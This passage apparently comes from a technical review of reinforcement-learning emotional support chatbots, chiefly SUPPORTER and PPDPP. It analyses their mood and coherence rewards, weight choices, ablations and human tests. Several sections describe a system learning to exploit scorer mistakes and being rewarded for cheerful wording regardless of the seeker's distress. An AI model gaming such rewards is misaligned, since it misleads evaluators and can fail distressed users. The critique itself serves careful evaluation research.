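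For the keyword tasks, Zhou and colleagues built a graph of 2,433 keywords from ESConv. They linked words that occur in neighboring messages more often than chance would predict, as measured by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose "fired" occurs in 1 percent of seekers' messages and "unfair" in 2 percent of the replies. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.02 percent of exchanges. If they actually occur together in 0.1 percent, their PMI is log 5, or 1.61. Each keyword is linked to the words with which it has the highest PMI.

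Forward links lead from the conversation so far to the reply, and backward links connect the reply with the seeker's next message. In an example about a school closure, forward links lead from "close" to "understand" and "frustrated". An expert predicts keywords in the reply by looking up the neighbors of the words already used and averaging their representations, giving more weight to those that matter most in this conversation. It predicts keywords in the seeker's next message by following three links in a row, first to likely words in the reply, then to likely words in the next message, and then back.

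A keyword in the graph has on average 33.9 positive neighbors and 8.5 negative ones, so about four in five links lead to a positive word. This affects the coherence rewards, which count links.

The last term in the experts' loss keeps their average output close to the encoder's original summary of the conversation. Its weight is only 0.00001, so the experts can still specialize.

### Choosing two experts for each reply

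SUPPORTER produces a reply in four steps:

1. The encoder processes the conversation and its keywords, and the experts transform the result.
2. The policy chooses one expert, and BlenderBot's decoder turns that expert's output into a sequence of tokens called a prompt.
3. SUPPORTER adds the prompt to the conversation, drops the separate list of keywords to save space, and encodes the result. The policy then chooses an expert again, and the decoder writes a second prompt.
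4. The encoder processes the conversation with both prompts, and the decoder writes the reply.

For example, the policy might first choose the expert for negative current emotions and then the one for positive reply keywords. It can choose the same expert twice, so there are 64 possible sequences. Each action is therefore much coarser than choosing a word, as in CheerBots, where the policy chose only the reply's emotion.

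Zhou and colleagues trained the policy with REINFORCE. One small network assigns a probability to each expert, and another estimates the expected reward as the baseline. After each choice, SUPPORTER generates a reply from the updated conversation and scores it with the four rewards. The later score counts 0.99 times as much as the earlier one.

Both choices belong to the same reply. The policy gets no reward for what happens later in the conversation, although Zhou and colleagues present the task as multi-turn. If a question at turn 3 allows a much better suggestion at turn 6, the reward for the question does not reflect that improvement. CheerBots, by contrast, rewarded its policy for the change over three simulated turns.

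Training had two stages. In the warm start, which lasted five epochs (passes through the training data), SUPPORTER learned the experts' prediction tasks and imitated the recorded replies. Joint training then lasted three epochs and added the rewards:

joint loss = policy loss + imitation loss + average expert loss

The imitation loss keeps its full weight during joint training, so SUPPORTER still learns its wording largely from human-written responses. The rewards mainly influence which experts it selects. The policy also includes the encoder, so the rewards can change how SUPPORTER represents a conversation.

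With the warm start, the policy produces readable replies for the rewards to score from the beginning. Without it, the rewards would at first guide a choice between untrained experts. Zhou and colleagues still list the instability of reinforcement learning as a limitation.

### Scoring mood

Both mood rewards use *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base* (Hartmann, 2022), a classifier on Hugging Face. It gives a text probabilities, summing to 1, for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. For example, "I love this!" gets 0.977 for joy. Zhou and colleagues measure a text's level of positive emotion by its "positive emotion scores", which must be mostly the probability of joy, since surprise is the only other category that could be positive.

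Hartmann trained and tested the classifier on nearly 20,000 texts from Twitter, Reddit, students' reports of their own feelings and television dialogue, with equal numbers for each category. It categorized 66 percent of the test texts correctly, compared with 14 percent for random guessing. The sources didn't include emotional support conversations, and Zhou and colleagues don't report a separate test on ESConv.

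The score measures the classifier's confidence that a text expresses joy, not how joyful the text is. A score of 0.5 may mean that the text is mildly cheerful or that the classifier is uncertain. Hope, relief and calm have no separate categories, although they may be the best outcome a distressed person can expect from a conversation. A classifier could reasonably label "I think I can manage tomorrow" as neutral, even though it would be a good sign from many seekers.

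SUPPORTER's rewards don't use any of the ratings that ESConv's seekers gave. Zhou and colleagues write that the ideal reward model would learn from people's feedback, but that this has to be weighed against its cost.

### The conversation-level reward

The conversation-level reward compares the positivity of SUPPORTER's reply with that of every message the seeker has written so far:

conversation-level reward = Σ cos(π/2 × t/10) × (positivity of the reply − positivity of the seeker's message at turn t)

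The sum runs from turn 1 to the current turn, T, and the maximum number of turns is 10. The cosine starts near 1 and falls to 0 at turn 10. PEGE's progress schedule changed sign halfway through, but SUPPORTER's only shrinks.

Suppose the seeker's first two messages score 0.1 and 0.2, and the reply at turn 2 scores 0.5. The reward is 0.99 × (0.5 − 0.1) + 0.95 × (0.5 − 0.2), or about 0.68.

Zhou and colleagues want the difference to be at least zero and to grow over the conversation, so that empathy dominates early and encouragement later. They treat a difference of zero as empathy, because the reply is as positive as the seeker's message, and a positive difference as elicitation. But the formula never favors a difference of zero, because a more positive reply always gets a higher reward, even at turn 1. The effect gets stronger as the conversation goes on because each turn adds another term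 to the sum. Raising the reply's positivity from 0 to 1 adds 0.99 to this reward at turn 1, 4.35 at turn 5 and 5.85 at turn 9.

The seeker's own scores raise or lower the reward by the same amount for every possible reply, so they never change which reply earns more. Although the reward is defined as a change in mood, it ranks replies only by how positive they sound. HappyBot's comparison model, which Shin and colleagues rewarded for its own positive wording, had a similar incentive.

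### The turn-level reward

The turn-level reward is meant to bring in the seeker's reaction. It compares the reply with the seeker's next message in the recorded conversation:

turn-level reward = cos(π/2 × T/10) × cos(π/2 × |positivity of the reply − positivity of the next message|)

The second cosine is 1 when the two scores are equal and 0 when they are as far apart as possible. In the example above, if the seeker's next message scores 0.3, the reward is 0.95 × cos(π/2 × 0.2), or about 0.90. If the reply's positivity were also 0.3, the reward would be the full 0.95.

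This reward increases when the reply's mood matches that of the seeker's next message, whether or not the seeker feels better. If the next message is miserable, a miserable reply scores higher than a hopeful one. Neither mood reward includes the change in mood from the seeker's latest message to the next one, which Lubis and colleagues used to estimate a reply's effect.

The factor cos(π/2 × T/10) also conflicts with part of Zhou and colleagues' explanation. They write that the reward encourages the reply's positivity to move closer to the next message's as the conversation approaches its maximum length, which should make encouragement smoother in the later stage. But the factor falls from 0.99 at turn 1 to 0.71 at turn 5, 0.16 at turn 9 and 0 at turn 10, so matching counts less as the conversation goes on. The shrinking factor does fit their other aim of having the reward tolerate emotional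 fluctuations.

### Scoring coherence

The two coherence rewards check whether a reply fits the conversation so far and the seeker's next message. Each multiplies the output of a classifier by a factor based on the keyword graph:

coherence reward = (probability that the texts belong together) × e^(share of linked keywords − 1)

To measure coherence with the context, Zhou and colleagues trained a BERT-based classifier to distinguish contexts paired with their recorded replies from contexts paired with random messages from the dataset. The classifier also takes the keywords of both texts as input and is 85 percent accurate. They trained a second classifier in the same way on pairs of a reply and the seeker's next message, and it is 77 percent accurate. The lower accuracy is unsurprising, since people can answer the same reply in many ways.

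The keyword factor ranges from e⁻¹, or 0.37, when none of the reply's keywords has a suitable link, to 1 when all of them do. Suitable links are forward links from words already used when the reply is compared with the context, and backward links between the two sets of keywords when it is compared with the next message. If the classifier's probability is 0.9 and two of the reply's four keywords have links, the reward is 0.9 × e^(−0.5), or 0.55. With no links it would be 0.33. The share of linked keywords is undefined for a reply with no keywords, such as "I see", and Zhou and colleagues don't explain what happens then.

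These scorers are better suited to catching irrelevant replies than badly timed ones. A random message from another conversation will often concern the wrong problem, and the classifier learns to detect that mismatch. The coherence rewards are also supposed to discourage replies like "Come on! I believe you'll find a job", which is on topic for somebody who has just been fired but comes much too early. The incoherent training examples include few such replies, and only by accident.

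The links may also encourage positive language. About 80 percent of them lead to positive words, so a reply with positive keywords probably has a better chance of raising the factor. The size of this effect depends on how common positive words are among keywords in general, which Zhou and colleagues don't report.

### How the weights combine

The total reward is a weighted sum.

| Reward | Texts it compares | Scorer's accuracy | Weight |
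|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation-level | Reply and the seeker's messages so far | 66% | 0.1 |
| Turn-level | Reply and the seeker's next message | 66% | 1.0 |
| Context coherence | Reply and the conversation so far | 85% | 0.1 |
| Next-message coherence | Reply and the seeker's next message | 77% | 1.0 |

Zhou and colleagues chose the weights by grid search. They tried only 0.1 and 1.0 for each weight, compared all 16 combinations, and kept the best, but they don't say what measure they used. The search shows which of these two very different values worked better for each reward, but not whether 0.1 is close to the best weight.

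SUPPORTER gives higher weights to the two rewards that depend on the seeker's next message. Coherence with that message can add up to 1.0 to the total reward, while coherence with what the seeker has already written can add at most 0.1, even though the scorer for the already written messages is more accurate.

The weights on the mood rewards are harder to compare because the size of both rewards changes with the turn. One way to see their combined effect is to ask which reply positivity earns the most at each turn. Zhou and colleagues don't publish this calculation, but it follows from their formulas. Leave out the coherence rewards and suppose that the seeker's next message scores 0.3. If x is the reply's positivity, the part of the total that depends on x is

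0.1 × S × x + w × cos(π/2 × |x − 0.3|)

where w is the cosine for the current turn and S is the sum of the cosines up to that turn. The conversation-level reward pulls x upward, and the turn-level reward pulls it toward 0.3. The two balance when

sin(π/2 × (x − 0.3)) = 0.1 × S / (π/2 × w)

At turn 5, S is 4.35 and w is 0.71, so the right-hand side is 0.39 and x is about 0.56. At turn 8, the right-hand side is 1.17. A sine can't exceed 1, so the reward keeps rising until x reaches its maximum of 1.

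| Turn | Upward pull (0.1 × S) | Weight on matching (w) | Best positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Together, the mood rewards favor a shift from comfort to encouragement, as Zhou and colleagues intended. The shift starts slowly, and most of it happens between turns 5 and 8. From turn 8 on, the mood rewards are highest for a response with a positivity of 1.0, even if the seeker's next message scores 0. If a seeker reveals something terrible at turn 8, only the coherence rewards could change the preferred tone.

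The coherence rewards could be strong enough to restrain an overly cheerful reply. At turn 8, if the next message has a positivity of 0.3, raising the reply's positivity from 0.3 to 1.0 increases the mood total by about 0.23, so an equal drop in the next-message coherence reward would cancel the gain. At turn 10, where nothing in the mood rewards discourages a more positive reply, the drop would have to be 0.41. How often coherence restrains such replies therefore depends on whether the classifier and the keyword links register them as a poor fit.

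The weight of 0.1 on the conversation-level reward largely determines the timing. With the other value in the grid, 1.0, the best positivity in the same example would be 0.74 at turn 1 and 1.0 from turn 2, so the system would have almost no comforting stage. The grid included no value between 0.1 and 1.0, which would put the change between turns 2 and 8.

Zhou and colleagues' explanation of smoothness implies that matching should matter more late in the conversation. Replacing the cosine of the turn number in the turn-level reward with a sine, which grows from 0.16 at turn 1 to 1 at turn 10, would achieve this. But the pulls toward matching and positivity would then grow at about the same rate, so the best positivity would stay between 0.54 and 0.56 throughout, and the shift from comfort to encouragement would disappear. The printed formula therefore suits their main aim better, even though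 it doesn't produce the late smoothness they describe.

These figures describe what the rewards favor, and SUPPORTER's actual replies may differ. The policy can only choose between experts, and the imitation loss pulls the wording toward the recorded replies. A target such as 0.56 is also hard to hit with a classifier that may score most clearly cheerful texts near 1.

The schedule depends only on the turn number, so SUPPORTER shares PEGE's weakness of giving every seeker the same schedule. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that priorities should change from turn to turn, but bases this on how a user's needs change during the conversation.

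### Conversations longer than 10 turns

ESConv conversations contain 14.1 supporter messages on average. Supporters sometimes sent several in a row, so there are fewer turns if consecutive messages count as one, but some conversations probably still go beyond 10 turns. After turn 10, the cosine in the formulas becomes negative, so training would favor replies whose tone doesn't match the seeker's next message. At turn 12, for example, the cosine is −0.31, so a reply that matched perfectly would earn a turn-level reward of −0.31, while one that was as different as possible would earn 0.

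The conversation-level reward would also gain a negative term at each turn after the tenth, so the incentive for positive replies would shrink instead of growing. By turn 19 the negative terms would cancel the positive ones, and at turn 20 a less positive reply would earn a higher reward.

Zhou and colleagues may have avoided this by shortening long conversations or by treating every later turn as turn 10. They set the maximum to 10 without explaining how they handled longer conversations. The setup instructions for *Code for Supporter* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which cover the data, the reward models and the training scripts, don't mention the limit either. If they treated later turns as turn 10, the turn-level reward for those turns would be zero, and the only remaining mood incentive would be to sound as positive as possible.

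### Feedback on somebody else's reply

The two rewards with a weight of 1.0 both use the seeker's next message, which comes from a recorded conversation and responds to a human supporter. Zhou and colleagues describe this message as feedback that indirectly verifies whether a reply elicited positive emotion. But the seeker never saw SUPPORTER's reply, so the message can't show what effect that reply had.

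One test conversation illustrates the problem. A person lost their job after ten years because management disliked how they had resolved a customer's complaint, and they had no family to turn to about work. The human supporter asked whether any close friends could discuss new job prospects. The person gave a hopeful answer to that question, saying that they had been talking to a few friends, who agreed they had done nothing wrong, and that they expected to find a better job.

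SUPPORTER's reply at the same point was a fairly similar question, about whether the person knew anyone who had been through something like this, so the recorded answer is a plausible guess at how the person would have responded. The reply from MoEL, an older empathetic model that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison, was "I think that it is great you have a great job!" Someone who has just been fired would be unlikely to answer that with the same optimism. Yet scoring MoEL's reply with SUPPORTER's rewards would still mean comparing it with the same recorded answer. The reply's cheerful tone might match that answer quite well, and both texts are about jobs.

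In training, the recorded next message sets a target for the reply's tone and content before SUPPORTER writes anything. This target is somewhat useful because it indicates how the seeker's mood was developing and which subjects came up next in a conversation that mostly went well. A reply that fits it is likely to resemble the human supporter's, which makes the rewards a looser form of imitation. They become less informative as SUPPORTER's reply moves further from the human one, although exploring different replies is the main reason to use reinforcement learning.

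The problem is specific to using recorded messages in this way. Jaques and colleagues also took their rewards from users' answers, but those users were answering the replies that received the rewards. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, did the same on a larger scale, with 3.1 million messages that people wrote to a publicly available version of BlenderBot. For one measure, they used Hartmann's classifier, which also scores mood for SUPPORTER, and labeled a reply good if the person's next message expressed joy and had at least five words. They added the minimum length partly because the emotion classifiers had trouble with very short messages. SUPPORTER's mood formulas have no such minimum, although seekers write messages as short as "Hi!"

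Pang and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict this label from the conversation and the reply. For each new conversation, BlenderBot generated 20 candidate replies, and the system used the one with the highest predicted chance of a joyful answer. Each candidate received its own prediction, whereas SUPPORTER compares every candidate with the same recorded message. Crowd workers preferred the chosen replies to the original BlenderBot's by 9.5 percentage points. A language model judged 8.5 percent of the chosen replies controversial, compared with 17 percent of the original BlenderBot's. Pang and colleagues caution that avoiding controversy may also prevent people from discussing serious or upsetting subjects, which would be a considerable drawback in emotional support.

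When no real person has answered a reply, another option is to regenerate the rest of the conversation. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applied this to mental health support. A language model finds a message in a finished conversation that could have been better and proposes an alternative. A second model writes how the conversation might have continued from there, and a language model scores the result. Hong and colleagues had to train the second model on real conversations because many untrained models wrote overly agreeable answers. They also trained a version only on the quarter of conversations with the lowest rewards, to represent people who are harder to help.

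A generated answer is still a guess, but unlike the recorded message SUPPORTER uses, it can get worse when the reply gets worse. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) also trains its supporter with a simulated seeker and bases the reward on the seeker's responses.

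## What the SUPPORTER experiments showed

Zhou and colleagues kept about a tenth of ESConv, roughly 105 conversations, for testing. Each system received a recorded conversation up to some point and wrote the supporter's next message. They compared SUPPORTER with four other systems. MoEL and MIME are older models designed to show empathy, which MIME does by mimicking the user's emotion. BlenderBot-Joint is the ESConv model from Liu and colleagues that predicts a strategy before writing. Bart-Joint has the same design but uses BART, a different pretrained language model. Zhou and colleagues used it in place of MultiESC, whose code was unavailable, and describe the two as comparable in performance.

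| System | Perplexity | BLEU-2 | Distinct-2 | Conversation-level mood | Turn-level mood | Context coherence | Next-message coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoEL | 112.34 | 6.77 | 17.03 | 0.658 | 0.390 | 0.391 | 0.384 |
| MIME | 68.49 | 6.58 | 10.51 | 0.598 | 0.370 | 0.450 | 0.412 |
| BlenderBot-Joint | 14.78 | 7.17 | 24.65 | 0.611 | 0.398 | 0.710 | 0.459 |
| Bart-Joint | 16.05 | 7.92 | 21.98 | 0.635 | 0.402 | 0.723 | 0.475 |
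| SUPPORTER | 15.37 | 7.49 | 27.73 | 0.743 | 0.409 | 0.681 | 0.472 |

Lower is better for perplexity, and higher is better for every other metric. BLEU-2 measures word overlap with the human supporter's reply. Distinct-2 measures variety by dividing the number of different word pairs by the total number of word pairs.

SUPPORTER led most clearly on conversation-level mood, scoring 12.9 percent higher than MoEL, the next best system. On turn-level mood it was only 0.007 ahead of Bart-Joint. Its wording was the most varied, but its replies fit the context less well than those of BlenderBot-Joint and Bart-Joint.

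### The training rewards as measures of success

The last four columns of the table are the four rewards from SUPPORTER's training, computed on the test conversations. The other systems were trained without them. Reusing the rewards can show that training had the intended effect on new conversations, but not that the rewards measure emotional support. If the scorer makes a mistake, the system learns to exploit it during training, and its test score rises as a result. Suppose two replies would comfort someone equally well, but the classifier scores one 0.2 higher because it contains the word "glad". The system would learn to prefer that reply, and its mood score would rise without anyone feeling better.

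The conversation-level score is also narrower than its name implies, because it differs between systems only according to how positive their own replies sound. The differences in positivity are small. The formula multiplies a reply's positivity by a factor that averages about 4.15 over turns 1 to 10. If SUPPORTER's lead was spread evenly over those turns, its replies scored about 0.02 higher than MoEL's and 0.03 higher than BlenderBot-Joint's on the classifier's 0-to-1 scale.

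Zhou and colleagues don't report how the human supporters' replies score. Those supporters mostly succeeded in comforting people, so if SUPPORTER's replies already sound more positive than theirs, making them even more positive may not be an improvement.

SUPPORTER was trained to maximize a weighted sum of all four rewards, not just conversation-level mood. With the training weights (0.1 each for conversation-level mood and context coherence, 1.0 each for the other two), the averages in the table give totals of 1.023 for SUPPORTER, 1.013 for Bart-Joint and 0.989 for BlenderBot-Joint. SUPPORTER therefore scored about 1 percent higher on its own training objective than Bart-Joint, which had learned only by imitation. The two systems also used different pretrained models, which affects the comparison.

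Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can overfit to its reward function and expect larger reward models to make this less likely. A larger reward model would probably make fewer mistakes, but testing a system with the reward it was trained on would still hide any that remain.

### Why MoEL came second on mood

MoEL had the highest perplexity and the lowest coherence of the five systems. It still came second on conversation-level mood, ahead of both models built for emotional support. Zhou and colleagues found that it often repeated generic replies such as "I am glad I could help you", which score high for positive emotion.

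MoEL congratulated a fired employee on having a great job. Its reply expresses the speaker's joy, which the listener may not share. At the same point in the conversation, BlenderBot-Joint wrote, "I can tell you are really feeling badly about this." That reply is far more suitable, but a scorer that measures joy would presumably rate MoEL's higher.

SUPPORTER uses similar phrases. Later in the same conversation it wrote, "I am glad that I could be of some help to you." By then the seeker was confident of finding a better job, so the sentence fit. The classifier scores the reply alone, so it would have given the same score if the seeker had been in despair. SUPPORTER's varied wording suggests that its score didn't come from repeating a few stock phrases, though varied replies can also be too cheerful.

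### What each part contributed

To find out which parts of SUPPORTER mattered, Zhou and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | Conversation-level mood | Turn-level mood | Context coherence | Next-message coherence | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.743 | 0.409 | 0.681 | 0.472 | 7.49 |
| No mood rewards | 0.664 | 0.391 | 0.660 | 0.457 | 7.10 |
| No coherence rewards | 0.707 | 0.401 | 0.652 | 0.448 | 6.80 |
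| No emotion experts | 0.711 | 0.392 | 0.679 | 0.460 | 7.12 |
| No keyword experts | 0.728 | 0.394 | 0.636 | 0.443 | 6.74 |
| Experts without prediction tasks | 0.651 | 0.399 | 0.651 | 0.450 | 6.54 |
| Experts chosen at random | 0.683 | 0.395 | 0.657 | 0.454 | 7.23 |
| Warm start only | 0.629 | 0.402 | 0.644 | 0.444 | 6.74 |
| No warm start | 0.673 | 0.403 | 0.638 | 0.453 | 6.86 |

Conversation-level mood changed the most, falling by 0.079 without the mood rewards and by 0.092 without the experts' prediction tasks, so those tasks mattered at least as much to this score as the rewards did. Turn-level mood barely changed, with all nine versions scoring between 0.391 and 0.409. Zhou and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error for these scores, and they list the instability of reinforcement learning as a limitation, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance.

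The weighted total rose from 0.973 with the warm start alone to 1.023 after joint training. More than half of that gain (0.028 of 0.050) came from coherence with the seeker's next message, while the two mood rewards together contributed 0.018. Some of the improvement may come from further imitation, since joint training continued to train SUPPORTER on the recorded replies.

SUPPORTER's lower context coherence more likely comes from how it is built or first trained than from its pursuit of positive emotion. For example, it writes its reply from prompts produced by its experts, while BlenderBot-Joint predicts a strategy. Zhou and colleagues consider the lower coherence acceptable, arguing that a system has to sacrifice a little coherence to lead someone away from a negative topic. But in their ablations, coherence was only 0.644 after the warm start, before any rewards, compared with 0.710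 for BlenderBot-Joint. Joint training then raised it, and removing the mood rewards lowered it from 0.681 to 0.660. If the pursuit of positive emotion were to blame, removing those rewards should have raised coherence.

The SUPPORTER paper says that the version without a warm start greedily maximized the rewards at the expense of dialogue quality, which is also hard to reconcile with the results. That version's word overlap did fall, but it scored lower than the full model on all four rewards, and its perplexity was slightly better (15.01 compared with 15.37). The results still support using a warm start.

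The number of times the policy chooses an expert had a clearer effect.

| Choices per reply | Conversation-level mood | Turn-level mood | Context coherence | Next-message coherence | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.801 | 0.382 | 0.668 | 0.466 | 7.55 |
| 2 | 0.743 | 0.409 | 0.681 | 0.472 | 7.49 |
| 3 | 0.699 | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.459 | 6.71 |
| 4 | 0.673 | 0.413 | 0.594 | 0.431 | 6.10 |

A single choice of expert produced the most positive replies, but their tone was the furthest from that of the seeker's next message. Zhou and colleagues used two choices, which also gives the highest weighted total. One choice would have been better if conversation-level mood were the only measure of good support. With three or four choices, coherence and word overlap fell, possibly because prompts from more experts made the reply lose focus.

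### Whether encouragement came at the right time

SUPPORTER's rewards were supposed to make encouragement stronger as a conversation went on. To check this, Zhou and colleagues subtracted the average positivity of the seeker's messages so far from the positivity of the reply, and plotted the difference by turn. The difference tended to rise at first and then fall for every system. SUPPORTER followed the same trend as MoEL and MIME before turn 6, but stayed higher than the other systems after that.

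The higher level late in the conversation is expected, because the rewards favor more positive replies as the conversation goes on. But the early rise also appeared in systems trained without the rewards, so it can't be attributed to them. The later fall may have occurred because the replies became less positive, or because the seekers became happier, which would increase the average being subtracted.

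In one published conversation, SUPPORTER's encouragement was timed as planned but contradicted what the user had just said. A parent who couldn't afford Christmas presents for five children wrote that they couldn't craft and that anything they made would be bad. SUPPORTER acknowledged how hard it can be to make things, then told the parent it was okay to be proud of being able to make them. Zhou and colleagues cite this reply as an example of encouragement growing stronger. The human supporter also acknowledged the feeling, but said there must be something the parent could come up with that would make the children smile.

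### Conversations with crowd workers

The human test is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the reward models. Three crowd workers played the person seeking support in 100 situations from the test conversations, chatted with pairs of systems, and chose the better system on five aspects. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons SUPPORTER won, then the percentage it lost. The last two columns compare it with altered versions of itself.

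| Aspect | BlenderBot-Joint | Bart-Joint | No emotion experts | Experts chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 67.5–23.7 | 66.5–26.5 | 44.5–40.0 | 42.9–37.5 |
| Informativeness | 55.2–40.7 | 56.7–38.8 | 48.6–36.8 | 38.5–35.9 |
| Coherence | 53.8–31.8 | 45.4–43.8 | 53.7–35.7 | 55.1–32.4 |
| Supportiveness | 59.2–34.1 | 51.4–37.6 | 54.5–33.4 | 51.4–34.3 |
| Overall | 56.5–30.4 | 48.6–37.1 | 50.0–34.3 | 49.6–32.1 |

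SUPPORTER's advantage in supportiveness and overall preference was statistically significant in all four comparisons. The number of judgments is unclear, because a win rate of 67.5 percent would mean 202.5 wins if three workers had each judged 100 situations.

The workers found SUPPORTER more coherent than BlenderBot-Joint and about as coherent as Bart-Joint, although both had higher automatic coherence scores. Zhou and colleagues explain the difference by saying that one incoherent reply matters less over a whole conversation. Another possible explanation is that their classifier, which learned to spot replies taken from other conversations, misses much of what people mean by coherence.

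SUPPORTER's widest margins over these two systems were in fluency, even though BlenderBot-Joint started from the same pretrained model and had slightly lower perplexity. Some of BlenderBot-Joint's replies did read badly, such as one in which it said it loved the idea of "making toys and toys". Workers may have found SUPPORTER more supportive partly because it wrote better English, or they may have rated a system higher on everything once they liked it.

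The test also doesn't isolate the mood rewards, because the workers never compared SUPPORTER with the version trained without them. The closest comparison, with random expert selection, suggests that choosing experts with a learned policy produces better replies than choosing them at random. But the policy learned from all four rewards, so the coherence rewards could be responsible for the improvement. The test also left out MoEL, so it doesn't show whether people agree with the mood score that ranks MoEL above BlenderBot-Joint.

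The workers judged supportiveness by which system was more likely to change users' emotions from negative to positive. They were acting out other people's situations, so they had to imagine this change, and did not report any distress of their own. A more direct test of SUPPORTER's purpose would have had people with current problems rate their distress before and after the chat, as ESConv's seekers did, and would have included a comparison group.

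Zhou and colleagues suggest that psychological knowledge, such as cognitive behavioral therapy, could improve the system. They intend it only for the kind of everyday support that friends and family give, and do not claim that it helps in conversations about self-harm or suicide.

### SUPPORTER in later comparisons

Two later papers list SUPPORTER among their baselines, but both reuse its published scores instead of running it again. *Dynamic Demonstration Retrieval and Cognitive Understanding for Emotional Support Conversation* (2024) introduces D²RCU, a model that retrieves similar recorded exchanges as examples. The paper rescales each measure so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages the results. SUPPORTER averages 0.72, compared with 0.87 for PAL, another 2023 model, and 0.92 for the standard version of D²RCU. The average covers perplexity, word overlap and variety,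 but not SUPPORTER's mood or coherence scores.

*PRCCF* (2026) compares 15 models. SUPPORTER ranks twelfth on BLEU-2, which measures overlap with the recorded replies, with a score of 7.49. The paper's own model, which also retrieves examples, scores 10.71. SUPPORTER ranks third on Distinct-2, a measure of variety. Newer models now produce replies closer to the recorded ones, but that was not SUPPORTER's main aim, and the comparison does not measure mood.

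Copied scores are weak evidence even for that conclusion. SUPPORTER's scores come from the ESConv release with 1,053 conversations, while D²RCU and PRCCF used the release with 1,300. The same model's scores also vary between papers. BlenderBot-Joint has a perplexity of 14.78 and a BLEU-2 of 7.17 in Zhou and colleagues' table, but 18.11 and 6.18 in the two later papers. Several of the differences between models are smaller than this variation.

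The experiments could be properly rerun, since Zhou and colleagues have published their code, preprocessed data and trained coherence scorers. A rerun would be most informative if it used a mood measure that SUPPORTER wasn't trained on. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* similarly evaluates another system, a supporter trained to reinforce positive emotion, by its support skills and the intensity of the seeker's distress.

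Word overlap is a poor substitute for such a measure. In *Is ChatGPT Equipped with Emotional Dialogue Capabilities?* (2023), ChatGPT received one example and scored 4.53 on BLEU-2, compared with 6.57 for MISC, an earlier model trained on ESConv. People who talked to both preferred ChatGPT overall in 65 of 89 comparisons and MISC in 12. They preferred ChatGPT's suggestions by 73 to 3, but chose MISC for empathy by 40 to 16.

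## Language models rewarded by a simulated user's mood, from 2023 on

SUPPORTER compared each new reply with a message that a seeker had written to somebody else. From 2023, researchers avoided this mismatch by having a large language model play the seeker and answer each reply directly. CheerBots had already simulated the speaker, but with a small model trained on one collection of conversations. A large model can play almost any seeker from a written description. Because no real person takes part, a model also has to supply the seeker's mood.

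### Emotional support as a game with a goal

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, treated emotional support, price negotiation and tutoring alike, as conversations with a goal that the system either reaches or misses. Their method, PPDPP, was built around the 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. Its design remained in use; for example, *DialogXpert* (2025) also trains with a simulated seeker and a language model as critic.

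In PPDPP, ChatGPT plays a patient, whose problem, emotion and situation come from ESConv, and a therapist, who tries to reduce the patient's distress. ChatGPT also acts as a judge. After each exchange, it reads the conversation and answers a multiple-choice question about whether the patient feels worse, the same or better, or the problem is solved. Training changes only RoBERTa, a much smaller model that picks one of ESConv's eight strategies before each of the therapist's replies. The therapist's prompt then includes a fixed instruction for that strategy.

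The judge's answer becomes a number in three steps:

1. Each possible answer has a fixed value.
2. The judge answers the same question ten times, with some randomness, and a program averages the values.
3. If the average reaches a threshold, the conversation ends as a success. Otherwise it continues, up to a limit of eight turns.

Suppose the four answers are worth −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 (values chosen for illustration). If the judge answers "better" six times and "solved" four times, the average is 0.7.

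The reward for the last turn is this average, whether the conversation succeeded or ran out of turns, and the reward for each earlier turn is −0.1. If a conversation ends at 0.7 on turn 4, its rewards total 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it ends at the same score on turn 8, they total 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.

Deng and colleagues also apply a discount factor. Their printed formula gives the last turn full weight and shrinks the earlier penalties, which slightly weakens the pressure to finish quickly. However, they describe the factor as doing the opposite, making future rewards count less than immediate ones.

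The pressure to end conversations quickly may not suit emotional support. ESConv's human supporters sent about 14 messages per conversation, while PPDPP allows at most eight and penalizes each one that doesn't end the conversation. Asking what happened uses up a turn just as an empty remark does.

Deng and colleagues measured success on 130 test cases.

| System | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
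| ChatGPT without a planner | 76.9% | 5.10 |
| Planner that imitates human supporters | 73.1% | 5.24 |
| Planner trained only by reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 4.68 |
| Planner trained both ways | 84.6% | 4.56 |

Reinforcement learning solved ten more cases than ChatGPT alone, and imitation solved five fewer. Deng and colleagues conclude that learning from recorded conversations is far from adequate for emotional support. But the human supporters in those conversations weren't working under an eight-turn limit, so their choices may have been too slow for this test. Training and testing also used the same simulated patient and judge, so the success rate shows that PPDPP learned to succeed with them, but not that its strategies would help a person.

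Three annotators compared PPDPP's replies with those of other systems, including Ask-an-Expert, which consults a language model for advice before each reply. They preferred PPDPP to Ask-an-Expert for suggestions (52 to 12 percent) and overall (34 to 24 percent), but preferred Ask-an-Expert for comforting (27 to 14 percent). Rewarding a system for solving the problem quickly could well produce this pattern.

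In the negotiation experiment, reinforcement learning raised the rewarded measure, a score for how good the price was for the buyer, from 0.23 to 0.34, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 66.5 to 61.2 percent. The emotional support experiment had no second automatic measure that could have revealed a similar trade-off.

### Better-informed judges and longer views

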